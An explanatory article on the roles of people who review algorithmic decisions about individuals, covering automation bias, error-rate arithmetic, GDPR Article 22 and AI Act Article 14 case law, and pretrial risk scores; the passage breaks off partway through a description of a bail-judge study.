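# "Human in the loop" and "human as gatekeeper": people as checks on algorithmic decisions

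## What the two labels mean

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and armed forces use algorithms to help decide about people, and many require a person to take part before such a decision takes effect. The usual name for this arrangement, "human in the loop", covers two rather different jobs. Suppose a benefits office has to decide whether to stop a claimant's payments on suspicion of fraud. The office could give an official the file and a risk score, say 8 out of 10, and let the official decide. Or the system could review the file, conclude that the payments should stop and draft the letter, which the official then signs or sends back. In both cases, staff can truthfully tell the claimant that a person took part.

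The official with the score is an advised decision-maker, a person who makes the decision and treats the system's output as one input. The official with the draft is a gatekeeper, a person who must approve the system's finished output before it takes effect. Both are humans in the loop, because each must act before a decision is issued. A third office might let the system stop payments by itself while a supervisor, called a human on the loop, watches the list of stopped claims and steps in when something looks wrong.

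In all of these offices, the operator is the person who uses, reviews or approves the output in individual cases. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and sets the operator's task, time and instructions. An override is a decision by the operator that departs from the output. Rubber-stamping is approving the output without judging the case.

Ordinary usage is much looser than this. In machine learning the phrase often refers to people who label training examples, long before any decision about a claimant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) counts feedback, validation, decision-making and data labelling as ways of being in the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves the phrase for approving each decision, which on a strict reading leaves out the official with the score. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) include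 anyone involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. They acknowledge that this covers people whom others would place on the loop, as well as people with no real influence on the result. They chose a wide definition because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job, and a definition that required effectiveness would leave those people out.

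"Gatekeeper" has no settled definition. Crootof and colleagues use it almost in passing, for a rule in the European Union's draft AI Act under which two people had to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acted on it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Chiodo, Müller and colleagues borrow the phrase for a person who can only let a system proceed or halt it, and they classify that person as "on the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process. All three uses involve an approval at the end. The disagreement over how to classify a gatekeeper matters because a signature alone could satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop on one reading but not on another.

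### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting the arrangements by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, which they call a gate. A person is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, which they call a switch. A simple test is whether decisions still go out when the operator is off sick. They do with a switch, though nobody checks them, while cases pile up behind a gate.

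A person who must sign off on an output before it can take effect is in the loop, even if the sign-off is routine. If the output would take effect without approval, a supervisor who watches and lets it pass makes no causal difference to that output. The supervision may still be valuable, because the supervisor would have vetoed a defective output.

Engineers have long used a different scale, which ranks levels of automation from a computer that gives no help to one that acts entirely alone. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the ten-level version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. Baum and Laux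 argue that the person's role changes in kind between these two levels, from a gate to a switch. If the operator does nothing, the action doesn't happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The advised decision-maker sits lower on the scale, where the computer only offers or suggests options.

The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for the first decision and on the loop for the second. Crootof and colleagues make the same point about lifts, which no longer have operators but still need a passenger to choose a floor. In the benefits office, an official may sign every letter while nobody reviews how the system chose which claimants to investigate, so a claim that there is a human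 in the loop needs to specify which decision it refers to.

Both officials at the benefits office are gates, so the causal test does not distinguish them. They differ in how much of the decision already exists when they start work. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner. It can present one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the route with the driver step by step, beginning with when and where to travel. A gatekeeper is like the driver who is given one finished route, while an advised decision-maker has more of the problem still open.

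In practice the two roles can overlap. An official who always follows the score is effectively a gatekeeper, and a gatekeeper who studies the file before opening the draft does much the same work as an advised decision-maker. Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgment without the system, which helps to tell the roles apart. They think a judge with a risk score could, through independent legal reasoning and impressions of the case. A clinician who has long worked with a hospital alarm system may have absorbed the way it assesses risk, in which case even an override draws partly on the system's assessment of the patient. They accept that this independence is a matter of degree and leave open how to measure it.

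The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A controller compares the state of a machine with a target, makes a correction and compares again. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) describes how engineers in the decades after 1940 began to model the whole closed loop of communication, decision and control with the human operator inside it. Autopilots and plant computers then took over much of the correcting. By the time of the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), automation had created many jobs that gave operators very high responsibility and very little to do. The debate over autonomous weapons made the distinction between humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop politically important. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report separated weapons that fire only on a human command (in the loop), weapons that a human can override (on the loop) and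 weapons that need no human (out of the loop).

When the vocabulary moved from machines to decisions about people, it no longer implied that the human would get reliable feedback. A pilot who makes a wrong correction usually sees the aircraft respond, but an official who signs a wrongful refusal may never learn of the mistake.

### Why the operator is at the centre

However the deployer divides the work, the operator becomes the main safeguard, partly because designers, data suppliers and testers have finished by the time an output appears. Crootof and colleagues note that a person who checks for errors is often the last one able to affect the outcome. The operator can also see the individual case. Their example is a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's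 Witness who refuses them. A physician who knows the patient can correct for that. The operator is also recorded as the person who decided, so people ask the operator for reasons and blame the operator if things go badly.

This is convenient for lawmakers because the operator is a specific person on whom they can place duties. Crootof and colleagues object that focusing on one person and one decision hides everyone else who shaped the result, including those who selected the training data, set the thresholds, bought the system or decided that staff must use it. An operator can do only what their ability, their resources and the system allow, and better instructions will not change those limits.

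The operator is often also the system's ordinary user. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), from a Dutch research programme on algorithms in public life, describes the typical overseer as the user of a decision-support system, who reviews the output and keeps authority over the final decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats "user" and "overseer" as roles that one radiologist can hold together. Baum and Laux are more wary of combining them. They argue that someone who must act for the process to run is a working part of it, and tends to lose the critical distance that oversight needs. They therefore say that a mandatory approver is not, in that capacity, an overseer at all. AlgoSoc's usage shows that not everyone follows this definition, but whether approvers lose critical distance is an empirical question that does not depend on it.

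### What the person is there to do

Whether an operator "works" depends on what for. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say, and they distinguish nine purposes:

- correcting the output, whether it is factually wrong, unsuited to an unusual case or biased;
- resilience, which means taking over or shutting the system down when it fails;
- giving reasons that the affected person can accept or contest;
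- protecting dignity, so that people do not feel reduced to their data;
- bearing legal or moral responsibility;
- standing in for regulators or human values, as a sign that someone has done something about the risks of automation;
- friction, since people are slow and some processes should not run at machine speed;
- being a "warm body", whose main function is to keep a job in existence;
- acting as an interface between the system and the people who deal with it.

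A person can serve one of these purposes and fail another. An official who signs every draft unread corrects nothing, but still slows the process a little, holds a job and can take the blame. Someone else might catch many errors but never write down a reason that a claimant could use in an appeal. Crootof and colleagues also warn that reasons written afterwards may only rationalise the algorithm's output.

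Correction is the purpose that comes up most often, and their account of Michigan's unemployment agency shows both its appeal and its limits. The agency's MIDAS system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check and, if they did not answer, began taking money from their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of review exactly. Even if review accounts for the whole gap, the reviewers still let through many false accusations.

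### Trust, attention and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. An official with nothing else to go on is behaving sensibly in following a score that is right nineteen times in twenty. The bias appears when the official follows the score even though the bank statements in the file contradict it. It differs from rubber-stamping because it can affect someone who reads the whole file conscientiously. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, names such overtrust as one reason automated processes go wrong. One of its examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a fraud-detection system combined with human oversight led the tax authorities to wrongly demand repayments from over 20,000 parents.

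Attention is a separate difficulty. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument about it in *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge held that the operator's contribution may therefore become more crucial as automation advances, while the operator becomes less able to make it. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time an emergency calls for unusual skill.

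Bainbridge's most radical point is that if an organisation installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". For decisions about people, the objection is strong where the official sees only the data that the system has already used, and weaker where the official has spoken to the claimant or holds a letter that the system never processed. The half-hour limit applies most directly to a supervisor on the loop, because a gatekeeper at least has to do something with each case. The point about fading skills applies to almost any office, especially one whose newer staff have only ever signed drafts.

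A recent experiment with AI agents suggests that alertness can fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants who had just seen an agent fail visibly fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the paper treats the pattern as suggestive. Participants who missed a defect often reported high confidence.

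People who carefully inspect every item still tend to miss rare targets, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes this from the vigilance problem, because vigilance experiments use signals that quickly disappear, whereas a screening image stays up until the reader moves on. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an early result in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images with a target dropped from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more.

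The explanation depends on the difference between sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. When targets are rare, it is mostly the criterion that changes. People want more evidence before reporting a target, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms.

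Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a setting where half the cases were positive. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers among those also affected, and describes the effect as hard to reduce. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

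For an operator, the rare target is a wrong output. A better system makes wrong outputs rarer, so the share that the operator catches may fall as the system improves. How far this holds outside image reading is uncertain. In experiments on road hazards and blood cells described by Caruso and colleagues, rarity made people less willing to report the rare category only when they received feedback on their accuracy. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks became more willing to report it. Operators who never learn which approvals were mistaken might therefore behave quite differently from participants in the standard experiments. Adding a second reader may not solve this, because the second may miss the same cases as the first. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people who face the same low rate of positives can make correlated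 errors.

### When review lowers the error rate

For yes-or-no decisions, a little arithmetic shows how good a reviewer has to be. Let e be the system's error rate. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the operator stops or corrects, and let f be the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the operator wrongly rejects or changes. Wrong final decisions come from wrong outputs that slip through and from correct outputs that the operator spoils:

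final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review improves on the system only if this is less than e. Subtracting e from both sides leaves (1 − e)f < ec, which is the same as

c/f > (1 − e)/e

Take an operator who catches 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 2% of correct ones. For 10,000 cases the results are as follows.

| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
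| Wrong outputs | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that slip through | 300 | 60 |
| Correct outputs that the operator spoils | 190 | 198 |
| Final errors | 490 (4.9%) | 258 (2.58%) |
| Outputs approved unchanged | 9,610 (96.1%) | 9,762 (97.6%) |

The operator lowers the weaker system's error rate slightly, from 5% to 4.9%, but more than doubles the better system's, from 1% to 2.58%. The ratio c/f is 20 in both columns, but to reduce errors it must exceed 19 in the first and 99 in the second. If the operator wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs, no catch rate would be high enough at a system error rate of 1%, because those overrides alone produce 198 errors where the system made 100. Rejecting more outputs does not by itself solve the problem. Crootof and colleagues note that a classifier tuned to catch more true cases will typically raise more false alarms too, and the same trade-off applies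 to people.

The approval rate, the share of all outputs that the operator lets through unchanged, is a very poor measure of whether review helps. It is 96.1% where review helps slightly and 97.6% where review does harm. An operator who rejected 3.9% of outputs at random would also approve 96.1%, and with the weaker system would raise the error rate to about 8.5%. An operator who approves everything leaves the error rate unchanged, which in the second column is a better result than the diligent operator's.

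All of this assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm, which is often untrue. Wrongly stopping a poor family's income is worse than paying one ineligible claim for another month, so a reviewer who prevents one wrongful stop but causes several ineligible payments may be well worth having. With the better system in the table, the operator would break even if catching a wrong output prevented about five times as much harm as a false override caused. The example also holds c and f fixed while the system improves, but the experiments on rare targets suggest that both would change.

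To apply the formula to a real office, someone has to find out which outputs were wrong. The deployer's software counts approvals automatically, but measuring the catch rate and the false override rate requires an independent check on a sample of cases, including those the operator approved.

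## What the law asks of the person who decides

European law has two main rules about the role of people who check algorithmic decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts important decisions in which no person takes a real part. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. European law doesn't set a minimum share of wrong decisions that these people must catch. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but the Article 14 duties begin only in December 2027 because lawmakers postponed them in July 2026.

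### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the GDPR's articles, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a similarly significant effect. The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, even though it is worded as a right, so organisations must comply whether or not anyone complains.

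The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law permits it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. If it relies on a statute, the statute must provide suitable safeguards.

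The restriction does not apply when an official really decides the case before the letter goes out. A review after a complaint is instead a safeguard on a decision that a machine has lawfully made. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, considers this later check weak, because people have to know they can ask for it and the harm can continue while they wait.

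The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rule by having someone sign off on each decision. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines finalised in 2018, under which human involvement counts only if it is more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a profile without any actual influence on the result does not count. The guidelines are the regulators' interpretation and do not bind courts. EDPS (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, lists two related mistakes. One is to assume that there is no automated decision if a human supervises the system, and the other is to assume that operators have the authority to decide.

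### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so the applicant went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice as case C-634/21.

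The court ruled on 7 December 2023, working through the conditions in Article 22 in turn:

- There has to be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability.
- The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did, since it was a form of profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person.
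- The decision has to have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

Producing the score was therefore an automated decision, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation from the bank, which generally did not know how the score was produced, but not from SCHUFA, which did. The Dutch government's summary of the judgment, in the Senate paper Eerste Kamer (2025), says that Article 22 can apply even though a human takes the final decision.

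The ruling matters a great deal for people who make decisions with algorithmic advice. The bank's loan officer was in the loop by any usual definition and was presumably free to ignore the score, but the ruling depended on how much the score determined the outcome in practice. That is a sensible test, though agreement between officer and score is ambiguous evidence, because a conscientious officer with a very accurate score would follow it nearly every time, as would one who deferred to it without thinking. The difference mattered little to the applicant, since the score settled the outcome either way.

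The court did not define "strongly", so national authorities have had to interpret it. In the Netherlands the question arose over government systems that select people for fraud checks. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in its advice that agencies do not need a specific law to select cases by automated risk assessment, as long as meaningful human intervention follows (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). Agencies must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. On this view, a benefits office could let software choose which claimants to examine, but an official would have to judge each case before the office stopped anyone's payments.

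### Uber: when the reviewer does not count

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the quality of human review, which did not affect the outcome in SCHUFA. Drivers had brought the case after Uber deactivated their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and Uber maintained that employees in a specialist risk team then investigated and made the decisions. A district court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

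The appeal court concluded that the human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was not much more than a symbolic act, so the deactivations fell under Article 22. Uber had given the court no information about the qualifications or level of knowledge of the employees involved, and had not shown that anyone spoke to the drivers in person before deactivating them.

The judgment depended on what Uber could prove. The court did not re-examine whether the fraud allegations were true, and it did not need to. Drivers cannot find out what happened inside a company's risk team, so it seems fair that the company should have to show that the review was genuine. But the evidence the court found missing concerned how the reviewers worked, and well-qualified reviewers who interview every driver could still miss most of the false accusations.

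### What Article 14 adds

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate products. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

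- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of the possibility of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, as this clause does. It was already in the Commission's original proposal, quoted in a Harvard report (Berkman Klein Center, 2021), and is aimed particularly at systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. The requirement is rather modest. The provider must enable the overseer to be aware of the bias, which it might try to do with a paragraph in the manual, but people can be aware of a bias and still have it.

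A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. There is good reason to distrust a single reviewer. In Fussey and Murray's research on live facial recognition in London, which Green cites, police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Separate checks should stop the second reviewer from deferring to the first, although both may still find the same wrong face convincing. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and these are the fields in which authorities have most use for the technology.

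The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer. The provider must identify the oversight measures and either build them into the system or specify what the deployer should do. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to AlgoSoc, the responsibility lies primarily with the provider. That suits a law about products, but it is slightly odd for human oversight, because even if the provider supplies an override button, the deployer decides whether the official has two minutes per case or twenty. Neither article sets a minimum time.

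### What changed in 2026

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus simplification package, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which covers recruitment, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

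The Act will cover systems already in use when the duties begin only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that leaves an old scoring system unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 14 for as long as the system lasts. The same regulation weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 still requires trained overseers.

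Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a contract could have justified automation even where a human could have taken the same decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found in March that member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the structural changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October, and the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists no change to Article 22 among the position's GDPR provisions. That position is still only a proposal, and talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed their own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise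 simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### Presence or capacity to intervene

Baum and Laux argue that Articles 22 and 14 require structurally different things. As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a human was present in the decision chain, so a perfunctory gate can satisfy it. Article 14 depends on whether a person is prepared and able to intervene, so it requires a working switch. They conclude that a well-run switch under Article 14 may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to require.

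The law now seems to consider whether a person has the capacity to affect a decision, although the words "based solely on" can fairly be read as asking only whether a person was involved. Uber had people in the chain, but the Amsterdam court decided that they did not count. Regulators also consider capacity when they test whether the person has authority and competence. After SCHUFA, a loan officer's presence may not settle whether an automated decision took place.

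Article 14 doesn't fit the scheme perfectly either. The two-person rule counts as a gate under Baum and Laux's own causal test, because no one may act on a match until both people have confirmed it. The clause on automation bias mainly concerns systems that advise human decision-makers, so the drafters evidently thought that the person making the decision could also be the overseer. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles as long as the roles remain distinct, but Article 14 does not make that distinction.

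Article 22 applies to an individual decision, which the person affected can challenge, whereas Article 14 applies to a system's design. A provider can comply with Article 14 even if no operator ever uses the override. Complying with one article therefore does not guarantee compliance with the other. Suppose a benefits office's software stops payments by default while a trained supervisor watches the list. The system might satisfy Article 14, but the office would breach Article 22 unless one of the exceptions applied. Conversely, an official who decides each case from the file may keep the office from breaching Article 22 even though the system came with no usable information about its limits.

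### Three tests of "meaningful" involvement

Regulators and legislators have begun to spell out what counts as real human involvement in a decision. The most detailed European attempt is *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The version released for consultation in March of that year starts from the context that a person can have and an algorithm lacks. A system might flag a very large amount as fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. Reviewers need room to take such things into account. Otherwise, the decision could still count as solely automated.

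The document warns that reviewers have biases of their own. An interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership may start to doubt that judgment after seeing the algorithm's score of 9, because a number looks easier to defend than an impression. The organisation's interests can also influence reviews, as when a firm that handles claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to find for policyholders too often. The regulator issued the final guidance on 23 July 2025, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it still requires reviewers to consider factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, describes the guidance as a set of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance.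 An organisation can use these to make its reviews meaningful, but it could also fairly easily claim to have done so when it hasn't.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations that specify what does or does not qualify. The Act also makes the test less important, because organisations may now generally make significant decisions solely by automated means if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records.

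An example from the UK regulator, the ICO, shows how the test might work, although it still refers to the old Article 22. A recruiting manager receives each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review everyone, but in practice studies the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated. The manager is thus meaningfully involved in the decisions about some candidates but not others, even though the system is the same. An organisation can't rely on written instructions to review every case if nobody follows them.

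California's definition of human involvement is the most exact of the three. In 2025 the state's privacy agency adopted rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that use it for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care, must comply from January 2027. A human counts as involved only if that person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human's decision, but the agency dropped this from the final version. A business whose staff meet the definition therefore falls outside the rules, even if the output heavily influences their decisions.

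| | When a person's involvement counts | If it does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch guidance on the GDPR | The reviewer can weigh all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm lacks, and can depart from its output | The organisation may not make the decision unless an exception applies |
| UK Act of 2025 | The involvement is "meaningful", taking account of the extent of profiling | The decision is generally lawful, but the person must be able to learn of it, respond, contest it and obtain human intervention |
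| California's rules | The reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | The business must give notice and information and, with exceptions, let people opt out |

An official can meet all three tests whether they start from a score or from a finished draft. The tests depend on what the official knows, looks at and is allowed to change. The gatekeeper will often have more to prove, because a complete answer was on the screen before the review began. In Europe, SCHUFA may instead make things harder for the advised decision-maker, who can pass all three tests and still rely so heavily on a score that producing it counts as the decision.

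None of the three tests uses the catch rate or the false override rate, so a reviewer who makes an accurate system less accurate, like the one in the earlier worked example, could pass them all. Legislators may have reasons for this, since the right to have a person consider one's case may have value even if that person is no more accurate than the machine.

### What the policies assume

Green's survey suggests that this is a general pattern. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by their central principle. Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does. They come from Europe and from countries including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. For example, Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human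 to make the final decision where the impact is high. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges would use their own discretion. The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful".

Green found the 41 documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, and chose ten of them, on risk assessments in American criminal justice and child welfare, because they were controversial. The proportions in this sample are therefore a poor guide to how common each approach is worldwide. The more important finding is that the policies rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policies require. Those that discuss research on how people use algorithms mostly do so to raise a concern, usually about over-reliance.

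Green argues that a ban on solely automated decisions misses most of the controversial cases, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision in them, and that elsewhere it may encourage agencies to add a person for show. Letting people override an algorithm helps only if they override the right outputs, and Green reads most of the research as showing that they don't. Policies that call for "meaningful" review require that reviewers be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid depending on it. Green argues that reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree with the algorithm, and that this hasn't improved outcomes. He adds that none of the policies provides a way to tell whether a given review is meaningful.

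Green argues that permitting an algorithm on condition that someone oversees it is worse than a weak safeguard, because it makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt and leaves a junior official to answer for its mistakes. Green would instead make agencies justify the algorithm and the proposed oversight publicly, with evidence, before using either. This argument depends heavily on the empirical claim that people are bad at overriding algorithms, and their ability may well vary between a courtroom and a radiology department. The complaint about definitions is weaker now that California's rules, adopted three years after the survey, specify what a reviewer must know, examine and be able to change. But a business can meet that definition without any evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes.

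## Judges who see a risk score before setting bail

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home to await trial, and on what terms. One common condition is money bail, a sum the defendant must pay before leaving jail. The legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the trial. The judge may depart from the score, so bail judges are clear examples of advised decision-makers.

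*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Someone can lose a job after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

### What the judge sees

Most of the tools are quite simple. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) describes the one that Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013, which was a list of 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and having no verified local address for the past year added two. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The officer could tell the judge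 the risk level, the charges and an account of the incident, but not the points. The judge then decided within a few minutes, and the defendant was not on the call.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive a written report. The report gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. It also includes information the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's race, whether the defendant is homeless and the details of the charge. In about 8% of cases a pretrial officer advises departing from the algorithm, nearly always towards detention. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which is held by video link and generally lasts less than five minutes.

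Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk tools in criminal courts and find that most tools in use rely on traditional statistics, not machine learning. They cite a systematic review that assessed six pretrial tools by "area under the curve", a measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Given one defendant who would go on to misbehave and one who would not, a tool with a score of 0.7 ranks the riskier one higher about seven times in ten. A tool this accurate is useful but still leaves a judge many mistakes to correct.

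### Outcomes that nobody observes

To find out whether an override was right, a researcher has to know what the defendant would have done if released. If a judge releases someone against the tool's advice, court records later show whether that person came back. But nobody can find out what a detained defendant whom the tool would have released would have done, because a person in jail can't miss court or commit a crime outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and because of it, no one can work out a judge's catch rate or false override rate just by counting cases in the files.

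The same gap affects judges' incentives. McKay points out that the public may hear when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but jailing someone needlessly leaves no evidence of the mistake.

Judges detain some people for reasons that the risk score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. Detained defendants may therefore differ from released defendants with the same score, and an estimate that assumes both groups would behave alike if released may be wrong.

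Angelova and colleagues instead made use of the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a given shift. Judges therefore see similar defendants but release very different shares of them, from just over 70% to more than 95%. The method has three steps:

1. For each judge, plot the share of defendants released against the misconduct rate among those released.
2. Extend the line through these points to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. This estimates how many defendants would misbehave if the court detained nobody, which comes to 14.7%.
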